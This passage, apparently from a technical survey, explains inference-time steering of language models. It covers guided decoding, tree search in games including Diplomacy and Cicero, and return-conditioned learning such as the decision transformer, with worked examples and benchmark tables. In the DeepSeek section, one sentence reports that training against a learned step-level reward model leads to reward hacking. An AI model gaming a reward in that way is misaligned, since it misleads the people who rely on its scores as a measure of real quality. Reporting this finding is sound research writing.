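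The researchers drew 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and measured how often a classifier flagged at least one as toxic. The guide lowered this rate from 52.0% to 12.8% for GPT-2 Large and from 51.5% to 11.1% for GPT-3 Ada, which they could access only through an interface that showed the 100 most probable tokens. When human raters compared single continuations, they picked the guided text as less toxic only 10% more often than the reverse. The two results are compatible because the classifier test depends on the worst of 25 continuations, and most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless even without the guide.

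The guide can be the same model. *PREADD* (2023) computes each token's log-probability with and without an extra instruction in front of the text, then adds a multiple of the difference to the logits computed without the instruction. A multiple of 1 is ordinary prompting, and larger values exaggerate the instruction's effect.

### From attributes to rewards

Most reward models produce a score rather than a yes or no. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general token-level rule as the language model's log-probability plus a weighted score for the text so far. According to the paper, current methods differ mainly in how they define or approximate that score.

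Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use the expected reward of the finished text. Let $V(x, y_{\le t})$ be the average reward if the frozen model writes the rest. They prove that sampling from

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \exp\big(\lambda V(x, y_{\le t})\big)$$

gives the best trade-off at each token between expected reward and KL divergence from the model. They train a network called a prefix scorer to estimate $V$, either with FUDGE's labels or with the rule that a prefix's value equals the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the model's probabilities. The second option can learn from a fixed collection of texts that the model didn't write.

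The best choice at each token doesn't add up to the tilted distribution over whole texts. If an answer that mentions the price earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0, the probability of "train" is:

| Rule | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 10$ | $\lambda \to \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token, with expected reward | 0.732 | 0.968 | 1 |
| Tilted distribution ($\beta = 1/\lambda$) | 0.765 | 0.857 | 0.857 |

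With a large $\lambda$, the token-level rule always starts with "train", because that word has a higher average reward. The tilted distribution keeps the plane text that mentions the price, because it is just as good as the train text. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-level problem is more restrictive than the usual one.

They also propose a blockwise version, which draws $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens, keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and repeats. In their experiments it matched the reward of best-of-n with up to ten times fewer samples, partly because it selects repeatedly. Four rounds with $K = 4$ can make a text up to $4^4 = 256$ times as likely, the same limit as best-of-256, and the bound on KL divergence is four times that of best-of-4.

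### Correcting a poor forecast

The forecast that gives the tilted distribution exactly is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the model's continuations, not the exponential of the average reward. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) calls a learned estimate of this forecast a twist function and adds a procedure that compensates for the estimate's errors.

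The decoder keeps a population of partial texts, each with a forecast of the score the finished text will get. At each step, it extends every text by one token and weights the text by how much that token changed the forecast. It then draws a new population in proportion to the weights, so promising texts tend to be copied and poor ones dropped. At the last token, the decoder uses the finished text's true score instead of a forecast.

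Of 100 Lyon texts, about 60 begin with "train" and 40 with "plane". Correct forecasts for the price attribute are 0.4 for train and 0.1 for plane, and they produce a new population of about 86 train texts and 14 plane texts, which is the right split. If the forecast instead gives both openings the same value, the population stays at 60 and 40, and at the end about 24 train texts and four plane texts mention the price. A random pick from those 28 still gives the train 86% of the time, so the poor forecast wastes 72 texts but doesn't change the probabilities.

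That holds for large populations, but in a small one, copying can remove good texts early. For example, the population sampler for power distributions ended up with 64 texts that shared six beginnings.

Zhao and colleagues measured the divergence between the steered output and the true target when the decoder relied on the learned forecast alone, with no population. The models were small even for 2024. For toxic stories from a 33-million-parameter model, the divergence was 3.24 nats with FUDGE's training method and 1.11 with their own. Their method contrasts approximate samples from the target with samples from the current steered model. A model trained directly with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 0.98. When the task was to write 15 tokens that lead into a given ending, the divergences were 60.9 nats with FUDGE's method, 23.9 with their own and 19.4 with PPO, so a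 learned forecast can be very wrong when few continuations succeed.

### Sampling without a forecast

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, avoid the forecast altogether. Their method, QAlign, aims at the tilted distribution with the kind of sampler that Karan and Du used for power distributions, which rewrites a text from random positions onwards. A rewrite $y'$ replaces the current text $y$ with probability

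$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y') - r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\}$$

where $|y|$ is the text's length. The model's probabilities cancel because the model itself proposes the rewrites, so the method works without access to them. The reward model scores only finished texts. With $\beta = 0.5$, a rewrite of equal length that scores one point lower replaces the old text 13.5% of the time.

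After many steps, the decoder takes a majority vote over the texts in the chain, or uses minimum Bayes risk decoding where there is no single answer to vote on. Faria and Smith tested this on TÜLU3-8B-SFT, an open instruction-tuned model, with 1,024 samples per question. For comparison, they took votes from a version of the model that its developers had trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to human comparisons without a separate reward model. The scores are percentages:

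| Method | Average | GSM8K | MATH500 | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAlign | 67.1 | 87.8 | 58.0 | 75.4 | 51.5 | 62.5 |
| DPO model, majority vote | 65.6 | 87.9 | 55.8 | 76.2 | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| Majority vote | 62.3 | 86.3 | 49.4 | 72.6 | 43.7 | 59.4 |
| Reward-weighted vote | 59.2 | 85.2 | 53.0 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 62.2 |
| Best-of-n | 53.5 | 74.3 | 31.6 | 59.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 |

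QAlign's 13.6-point lead over best-of-n overstates what the sampler adds, because QAlign also uses voting. Plain voting without a reward model accounts for 8.8 of those points. QAlign's lead over the DPO model comes entirely from MATH500 and TruthfulQA, and the DPO model is slightly ahead on the other three tests.

QAlign kept improving with more computation in a separate experiment on GSM8K, which used a reward model trained for the task and up to 4,096 samples. Best-of-n led for a while and then declined. More computation brings QAlign, like soft best-of-n, closer to a fixed target distribution, whereas a larger $n$ changes the target of ordinary best-of-n. Under strong assumptions, Faria and Smith show that best-of-n approximates a tilted distribution whose $\beta$ shrinks as $n$ grows. If rewards are normally distributed, their formula gives a $\beta$ of 0.62 standard deviations for $n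 = 16$ and 0.32 for $n = 1{,}000$.

The fixed target distribution depends on $\beta$, which sets the weight of the reward relative to the model's own probabilities. To keep the chain moving, Faria and Smith chose a value at which the sampler accepted about half of the rewrites on 128 training problems from GSM8K. They therefore based the weight on sampling speed, and they used the same value for all five tests.

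Convergence also doesn't show that the target is a good one. QAlign only matched plain voting on a version of GSM8K with changed numbers and irrelevant clauses, where the reward model was less reliable. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) points out that earlier theory takes the reward model's accuracy as given, but in practice developers must learn the reward from a limited number of comparisons.

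Like best-of-n, QAlign has difficulty finding good answers that the language model rarely writes. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) addresses this limit by using the reward model's gradients to insert a few tokens that steer the text toward a higher reward.

### A reward from two versions of one model

An aligned model already contains a forecast. If training reaches the tilted distribution exactly, dividing a token's probability after training by its probability before training gives the factor by which that token changes the forecast. In the price example, conditioning raises the probability of "train" from 0.6 to 0.857, a factor of 1.43, and choosing "train" raises the chance of a price by the same factor, from 0.28 to 0.4.

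Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, use this ratio as the reward. At each step their decoder picks the token with the highest

$$\ln \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the instruction-tuned model from which the DPO training started. It considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the DPO model, the same filter as min-p sampling. Without the filter, the text usually degenerates, since a tiny absolute change in a rare token can produce an enormous ratio.

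They divide by the reference model's probabilities because an aligned model retains the reference model's tendencies. Suppose alignment lowers the probability of "train" from 0.6 to 0.55 and raises "plane" from 0.4 to 0.45. Greedy decoding still picks "train", but alignment-aware decoding picks "plane" because alignment raised its probability. Alignment-aware decoding is in effect DExperts with the aligned model as expert, the reference model as anti-expert, and an infinitely large $\alpha$.

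Berdoz and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on six preference datasets. For four of the datasets, they trained the DPO models on a tenth of the training data and used all of it to train the reward model for scoring. For the other two, they scored with existing reward models. Their decoder got the highest average reward in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, ahead of greedy decoding and best-of-2.

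The new decoder had smaller leads under other judges. GPT-4 mostly chose the new decoder's answers, but for the smallest Qwen model on one dataset, it chose those from greedy decoding of the DPO model 56% of the time. In a human study of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with 40 raters and 502 judgments, the new decoder won 73.5% of comparisons with best-of-2 and 58.7% with greedy decoding from the DPO model. With the reward model as judge, the win rate against greedy decoding on the same dataset was 72%. If about a quarter of the human judgments concerned greedy decoding, the margin of error is nearly nine points, so the 58.7% result is barely distinguishable from a tie.

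The method needs two model runs per token. Its results with PPO-trained models were mixed, which Berdoz and colleagues attribute to PPO not preserving the gap in probabilities that their decoder uses. When they replaced the reference model, whose probabilities the decoder divides by, with smaller general-purpose Llama models, the average reward on one dataset fell from 19.3 to 13.1 or lower.

### Taking the guide away

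With guided decoding, a developer can directly test where a preference comes from by removing the guide, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues steered the sentiment of GPT-2's writing. With neutral prompts, the unguided model wrote positive continuations 50% of the time. The guide raised this to 94%, and reversing the sign of $\alpha$ lowered it to 4%, so the preference for positive or negative text clearly came from the guide. The model still limited the guide's effect. With prompts that had always led GPT-2 to negative text, positive steering produced positive continuations only 36% of the time.

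The guide still depends on the model, because a correct forecast combines the designer's definition of success with the model's own tendencies in continuing the text. If another model wrote the first train wording only 10% of the time after "train", the correct forecast would be 0.1, and a guide that still used 0.4 would steer that model toward the train too often. Mudgal and colleagues report that their prefix scorer also worked on a model it wasn't trained for, so at least some of what it learned carries over.

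*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the steering reward as an incentive that need not match the user's utility. If users slightly prefer the plane but the model strongly favours the train, a designer might give the plane a large bonus to offset the model's leaning. Someone who inferred the users' preferences from the reward model would then greatly overestimate how much they prefer flying.

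When the guide's scores come from a language model, removing the guide may not remove the preference. In *PREADD*, the same weights produce the guided and unguided probabilities, so removing the guide only removes the instruction from decoding. In alignment-aware decoding, a developer who drops the reference model still has the DPO model, whose weights retain all the changes from preference training. Raters chose the DPO model's greedy-decoded answers in about 41% of comparisons.

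## Tree search

Guided decoding scores each partial text with a single forecast of how it will turn out. Tree search looks further ahead by trying several continuations, estimating how good they are, and using those estimates to choose the next step.

The best-known version is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which DeepMind's AlphaZero used to play chess and Go. MCTS needs a prior (a probability for each possible action) and a value estimate like those in guided decoding. In AlphaZero, a neural network supplies both. For text, the prior can be the language model's own probabilities. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) applied MCTS to text, with each token as an action. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) typically treats a whole sentence of reasoning as an action.

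### The four steps of a simulation

The search repeats a short routine, called a simulation, many times:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, follow the tree downwards. At each position, take the action with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

2. **Expand.** On reaching the edge of the tree, add a new position to it.
3. **Evaluate.** Estimate the value of the new position, either with a value network or by playing on to the end.
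4. **Back up.** Update the average value and the visit count of every action on the path.

Here $Q(a)$ is the average value found so far after action $a$, $p(a)$ is its prior probability, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of tries at that position. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the second term, which favours actions with high prior probability that the search has rarely tried.

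Suppose the goal of the trip to Lyon is to arrive on time, and $c=1$. The search has tried the train six times, with an average value of 0.5, and the plane three times, with values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The plane scores $0.6 + 0.4 \times 3/4 = 0.90$ and the train $0.5 + 0.6 \times 3/7 \approx 0.76$, so the next simulation explores the plane. It goes one step further than before, finds a connection that usually leaves late, and returns a value of 0.2. The plane's average drops to 0.5, and the scores are now 0.75 for the plane and 0.77 for the train, so the following simulation explores the train.

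After the last simulation, the agent takes the most visited action or samples one with probability proportional to its visit count. Some versions first raise the visit counts to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is a temperature.

Beam search also keeps several partial texts, but it ranks them by probability alone, so the late connection would not affect its ranking. Some decoders add a value estimate to beam search's ranking. *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (2022) points out that MCTS differs from these decoders because it can explore texts longer than the current one before it chooses the next token.

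### How much of the choice comes from the prior

AlphaZero's designers wrote the selection rule by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a problem much like the one behind reward training. The share of visits that each action receives tracks the policy

$$\bar{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi}\left[\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)\right], \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

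where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The first term is the expected value and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. The solution is

$$\bar{\pi}(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,p(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

with $\alpha$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. If this target stays fixed, no action's share of the visits differs from it by more than $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$, which is about one percentage point for two actions and 100 simulations.

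For large $N$ the weight $\lambda_N$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a hundred times as many simulations give the prior about a tenth of the weight. If the plane has a value of 0.6 and the train 0.5, the prior's preference for the train gives way as follows. The last column applies the same weight in the tilted distribution, where the penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$:

| Simulations | $\lambda_N$ | Plane, tree search | Plane, tilted distribution |
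|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.264 | 49% | 49% |
| 100 | 0.098 | 64% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 84% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 94% | over 99.9% |

The last two columns differ because their KL terms take the two distributions in opposite orders. Tree search's penalty becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to an action that the prior allows, so the worse option's probability falls slowly, whereas under the tilted distribution it falls exponentially.

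As with best-of-n, more computation alone can change the recommendation. With the same prior and values, the search recommends the train after ten simulations and the plane after a hundred.

The prior also keeps more influence than the table suggests. The formula applies separately at every position in the tree, and a position several steps down may have only ten visits when the first has a thousand. The values that reach the top therefore come mostly from continuations that the prior favours. An action with a very low prior may get no visits. If an untried action starts with a value of 0, the best alternative has a value of 0.5 and $c=1$, an action with a prior of 0.001 is first tried after about 250,000 simulations.

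Grill and colleagues tested the theory by replacing the visit counts with the exact solution in a version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the exact solution did much better with five simulations per move, and the two performed similarly from about 24. The theory predicts this, because shares of only five visits are coarse estimates.

### Predicting human moves in chess and Go

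If the prior comes from imitating people, the penalty keeps the search close to human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, ran MCTS on top of Maia, a family of chess networks trained to imitate players of a given rating, and on a Go network trained on professional games. These are the percentages of human moves that each system predicted correctly, with 50 simulations per move:

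| Network | No search | $c=10$ | $c=5$ | $c=2$ | $c=1$ | $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, players rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, players rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go, professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

With a moderate amount of search, the output matched the imitation network less closely and human play more closely. The gains in prediction were about a percentage point or less, but the standard error was only around 0.1. Some settings that improved prediction also won over 90% of games against the same network without search. Search probably improved prediction because people plan ahead, and the network alone misses part of that planning. The results by rating fit this explanation, since the best $c$ was lower for stronger players, who presumably plan more. With too little weight on the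 prior, the search found moves that people don't play.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone moves at the same time, and a player usually needs help from others to advance. Ordinary MCTS doesn't work with simultaneous moves, because the value of a move depends on what the other players choose in the same turn.

Jacob and colleagues therefore built a different search, called piKL, with the penalty written in explicitly. Each player maximises expected value minus $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a network that imitates human players. The algorithm goes through many rounds in which every player adjusts to the others. As the rounds accumulate, the adjusted policy approaches

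$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,\exp\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big)$$

where $Q(a)$ is now the average value of action $a$ against the moves that the others have tried. This is the tilted distribution, with the imitation network in place of the language model and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

Suppose people in some position support their neighbour 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time. Supporting has an expected score of 0.20 and attacking 0.25:

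| $\lambda$ | Support | Attack | KL divergence from imitation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 85% | 15% | 0.015 |
| 0.03 | 63% | 37% | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 94% | 1.96 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

The two moves are equally likely at $\lambda = 0.05/\ln 9 \approx 0.023$. Above that value, the system mostly chooses the move people play more often, and below it, the move with the higher value estimate. Each move's value estimate is the same at every $\lambda$.

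In the actual game, Jacob and colleagues had the search consider up to 30 likely moves per player. The tree was very shallow, because the search looked only one turn ahead and used a value network to evaluate later play. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the search predicted human moves about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much as that network did against six copies of it. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5% higher than search without any penalty and predicted human moves about 6% more accurately.

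That second result arises because a move's value depends on how the other six players respond. Search without a penalty assumes that they optimise too. Staying near human play makes the forecast of their moves more accurate, and so improves the agent's own choices. DORA, an earlier agent that learned from scratch by playing against itself, became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but played poorly in the full game with anyone except copies of itself. The penalty's advantage was less clear when Jacob and colleagues drew all seven players from a pool of eight agents. The penalised search averaged 32.9% of the points and the unpenalised one 31.3%, with a standard error of 0.7 on each, so chance could account for the gap. The imitation network averaged 7.9%.

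In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an agent, Diplodocus, that drew $\lambda$ from a range of values when predicting the other players' moves and used a low $\lambda$ when choosing its own. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people and no messages between players, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third.

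### Cicero

Meta's Cicero also negotiated with other players by text. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*) entered it anonymously in 40 online games of Diplomacy. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Cicero's planner, which was based on piKL, chose the moves, and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote messages to suit them. For its own move, Cicero took the action with the highest value of $u(a) + \lambda \ln \tau(a)$, where $u$ is the expected value and $\lambda = 0.003$. A move that people are ten times as likely to make gets a bonus of only $0.003 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.007$. In the example above, Cicero would attack. It used a larger $\lambda$ to predict the other players' moves, so the conversation influenced those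 predictions more than its own move.

In one position, Cicero was playing France and offered England a truce. The planned moves depended on England's reply:

| England's reply | Cicero's plan |
|---|---|
| Agrees | Withdraw the fleet and move the armies away from the coast |
| Refuses, citing past attacks | Attack with the fleet and keep the armies on the coast |
| Agrees, if France also vacates two territories | Withdraw the fleet but keep the armies on the coast |

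This comes close to the working definition of a preference, since Cicero's move changed with the expected consequences, and it declined a friendly-sounding proposal that would have left it exposed. The ranking came entirely from the value function, which was produced by another round of training, and not from the language model. Experts rated messages from 126 positions and found 93% consistent with the planned moves when the language model was given the plan, compared with 83% when it was given only the board and the conversation.

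Cicero planned its conversations only for the current turn and didn't model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

### Tree of Thoughts

In Diplomacy, a separate network supplies the values. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead used a single language model, GPT-4, with one prompt to propose next steps and another to judge the resulting partial solutions.

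The main test in "Tree of Thoughts" was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is $(13-9)\times(10-4)$. The search took three steps, each combining two of the remaining numbers. After each step, the model rated each candidate's chance of reaching 24 three times, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the search kept the best five. This is beam search with a width of five, except that candidates are ranked by the model's stated judgements instead of its probabilities.

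| Method | Puzzles solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One chain of reasoning | 4 |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9 |
| Any of 100 chains correct | 49 |
| Tree, keeping the best one at each step | 45 |
| Tree, keeping the best five | 74 |

The third row is best-of-100 with a perfect judge, since it counts a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 chains reaches a right answer. If every chain had an independent 4% chance on every puzzle, 100 chains would succeed 98% of the time. The actual rate was 49%, so on about half of the puzzles the model almost never wrote a correct chain, and a perfect judge of finished answers had nothing to select. About 60% of single chains could no longer reach a right answer after the first step, which is roughly three words long.

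GPT-4 uses the same weights to propose steps and to evaluate them, so in effect it ranks steps in two ways. When it generates a solution, its probabilities often favour a first step that it would rate as impossible if prompted to evaluate it. The search follows the evaluations, and the person who wrote the evaluation prompt chose the criterion. If the prompt had asked for partial solutions that look elegant, the same weights would have steered the search elsewhere.

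### What search adds to selection among finished samples

Best-of-n also chooses a text by how it turns out, but only after the text is finished. Suppose a solution takes three steps, and the model finds the right one 10% of the time at each. One sample in 1,000 succeeds, so 30 samples contain a solution about 3% of the time. A search could instead draw 30 candidates for the first step, keep the most promising one, and do the same for the second and third steps. Both methods generate 90 steps, but if the search can always recognise a right step, it succeeds $(1-0.9^{30})^3 \approx 88\%$ of the time.

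The model rarely writes the first step, but the search chooses it because of what it makes possible later. All of the gain depends on judging unfinished work correctly. If the value estimate is no better than chance, the success rate falls back to 0.1%. The search can also amplify errors in that estimate just as much, because the 30-fold cap compounds over the three rounds.

### Learned values for partial solutions

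A common way to learn such judgements for mathematics is to have a model finish the same partial solution several times and check the answers. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) trains a value model this way, starting new completions from random points in existing ones. The value model predicts whether a solution will end up correct, incorrect or unfinished at the length limit. It then ranks blocks of text in a beam search.

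Decoders that use such a model differ in how much of the language model's ranking they keep. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) describes the same two options as Mudgal and colleagues. A decoder can reweight the language model's probabilities by value, or it can keep the blocks with the highest values. Under the second option, the language model's probabilities affect only which blocks the decoder can choose from. *KARL* (2026) uses the second option for an agent that looks up information. Whenever the agent writes a search query, a summary or an answer, a value model built on a small Qwen model picks the candidate most likely to lead to success. The system runs the whole search several times and combines the answers.

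### DeepSeek's negative report

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried MCTS while developing its reasoning model R1 but gave it up. According to the summary of DeepSeek's account in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), one reason was that a fine-grained value model is hard to train, so the language model couldn't keep improving through its own searches. Another obstacle is the number of options. A chess position typically has a few dozen legal moves, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token continuations.

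*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) also explains why the company abandoned reward models for individual reasoning steps, and its reasons apply to values for partial solutions too. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, and using a model trained to judge them leads to reward hacking. The Game of 24 avoids the first two difficulties because it has exactly three steps and anyone can check the arithmetic.

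The company instead used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. The first version, R1-Zero, improved its score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It learned to write long solutions in which it checks its work, drops an approach and tries another, so some of what a tree search does now happens within a single sampled text. There is no separate value model to inspect or replace, because the same weights that generate the text also determine when to turn back.

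DeepSeek warns that its failure with tree search doesn't show that the method can't work. Its reinforcement learning also failed at first, on smaller models, and succeeded only with larger ones. Models that reason at length still sometimes get stuck on a wrong path. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems with one sample, while at least one of 64 samples was right for 90.0% of them. DeepSeek suggests that voting or MCTS could complement R1.

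*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists AlphaProof and rStar among the systems that adapted Monte Carlo tree search to reasoning with language models. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds the search into reinforcement learning for mathematics, starting from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It picks the most promising unfinished solution anywhere in the tree, rather than always working down from the top. It also learns from failed attempts, and learning from the mistakes the model was most confident of scored 0.86 points higher than learning from mistakes chosen at random.

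*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) argues that training with tree search can still bring only modest gains over methods like GRPO because of the visit counts. In chess, two different moves lead to different positions, but in language two branches can express the same idea in different words. Suppose a search over complete texts has tried the first train wording ten times and nothing else. With $c=1$, that wording's exploration bonus has fallen to $0.24 \times \sqrt{10}/11 \approx 0.07$, while the second train wording still has a bonus of $0.18 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 0.57$. The search may then spend its next simulations repeating what it has already found about the train. The paper proposes learning counts that related branches share, so that a visit to one wording also counts towards the other.

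## Conditioning on a high return

Tree search finds good actions by trying out continuations at the moment of choice, but a model can also produce good actions without search. A developer trains the model on recorded sequences of actions, each labelled with its return (the total reward over the whole sequence), and then has it predict the likely next action given a high return. For chess, the developer could train the model on games by players of every level, labelled with their results, and then have it predict White's moves given that White wins.

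Researchers call this return-conditioned supervised learning, because the training is ordinary prediction with the return as an extra input. *RvS* (2021) puts many such methods into one framework, in which this input can also be a goal to reach.

### The decision transformer

The best-known version is *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021). It uses the same kind of network as GPT, with three inputs for each time step, in this order: the return-to-go (the sum of the rewards still to come), the state and the action. A recorded attempt becomes one long sequence of these triples.

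During training, the network learns to predict each action from the inputs before it, up to a fixed number of time steps back. In use, the procedure is:

1. Enter a target return and the starting state.
2. Carry out the action that the network predicts.
3. Subtract the reward received from the target.
4. Enter the new target and the new state, and repeat.

If the target is 10 and the first action earns 3, the network next gets a target of 7.

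Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network of roads. Every step has a reward of −1 until the traveller reaches the goal, and the training data contain only random walks. Some walks happen to take a short route to the goal from certain junctions. A model that has learned which steps go with which returns can generate the shortest path when it is conditioned on the highest possible return at every junction, even though it was never shown an expert's route.

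They tested the method on Atari games with 1% of the recorded play of an earlier learning agent. The comparison was with CQL, a leading method of the time that estimates the value of each action, and with plain imitation of all the data. A score of 100 is the level of a professional player:

| Game | Decision transformer | CQL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
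| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

On simulated walking robots, the decision transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL 63.9. However, much of this performance came from copying the best attempts. On eight robot datasets, a network that imitated only the top 10% of the data averaged 56.7, against 56.1 for the decision transformer. Learning from the weaker attempts as well helped when data were scarce, as on Breakout, where imitating the top 10% scored only 28.5.

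The return label mattered more than the transformer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a small, simple network with the same return input matched the decision transformer on most of the robot tasks. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) has the model predict a distribution over returns and sample the target from it, instead of having a person set it.

### A gamble that pays 10

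Suppose that half of the recorded attempts take a safe option that pays 1. The other half take a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, so its average payoff is 0.5. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the policy that a perfectly trained model would follow:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

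Here $\beta$ is the policy that produced the data and $g$ is the return entered as the target. The formula is Bayes' theorem. It raises the probability of an action when that action makes the return $g$ more likely. For the gamble it gives:

| Target | Safe option | Gamble | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitate the data) | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| Exactly 1 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| At least 1 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0.98 |
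| Exactly 10 | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |

Asking for a return of 10 always selects the gamble, because nobody who took the safe option got 10. This gives a lower average payoff than imitating the data with no target.

The model is right to treat a return of 10 as conclusive evidence that the gamble was taken and went well, because everybody who got 10 gambled. But this doesn't show that the next gamble is likely to go well. Estimating the chance of winning requires counting the gambles that returned nothing, and conditioning on a return of 10 excludes all of them. More data would only make the model more certain that people who get 10 have gambled.

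The survey for economists describes the general effect as choosing actions whose payoffs have a high upper tail instead of a high average. The usual way of setting the target makes this worse. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), developers generally start with a target above the theoretical maximum return, although targets that are much too high or too low reduce performance.

### When conditioning works

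Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method reaches its target, or nearly does, under three conditions:

- The target return occurs in the data with probability at least $\alpha$ from every starting state.
- Each action has a predictable result, so that the reward or next state differs from the expected one with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

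For attempts of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the target by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

With no randomness, $\epsilon$ is zero and the model gets the return the developer asks for. If that return is the best achievable and the data contain it, the policy is optimal.

A small amount of randomness can make the guarantee useless. The gamble's result is predictable 95% of the time, so $\epsilon = 0.05$, and a return of 10 occurs in 2.5% of attempts, so $\alpha = 0.025$. After dividing the payoffs by 10 to fit the formula, the bound is $0.05 \times 42 = 2.1$, which is larger than the range of possible returns.

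A better target solves the problem in the gamble, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give a case where no target does. One action wins 95% of the time, but the people in the data choose it only 5% of the time. The rest of the time they choose another action, which wins 5% of the time. Each action therefore produces half of the wins, so a model conditioned on a win chooses between them evenly. It wins 50% of the time, compared with 9.5% in the data and 95% for always choosing the better action.

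Conditioning can also fail without any randomness, because it learns from whole attempts. Suppose some recorded journeys go from Paris to Dijon and continue to Lyon by a slow road, while others start in Dijon and take a fast train to Lyon. No recorded journey goes from Paris to Lyon by the fast route, so the data don't show which first step leads to it. Methods that learn a value for each place can combine the leg from Paris to Dijon with the fast train, which researchers call stitching, because they first learn that Dijon is a good place to be. In one example without randomness, Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that conditioning needs around $10^{H/2}$ recorded attempts to beat the policy in the data, where $H$ is the number of steps, or ten billion attempts for 20 steps.

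In their experiments, a simulated point had to reach a goal surrounded by a ring with negative rewards. The data came from random walks, and a walk that reached the goal had usually spent longer in the ring. Return-conditioned models never learned to get a positive return. These models did well when the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, and also at a hand-manipulation task with only 25 human demonstrations, where one of the value-based methods was unstable. With 5,000 demonstrations, the value-based methods recovered.

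### Removing luck from the label

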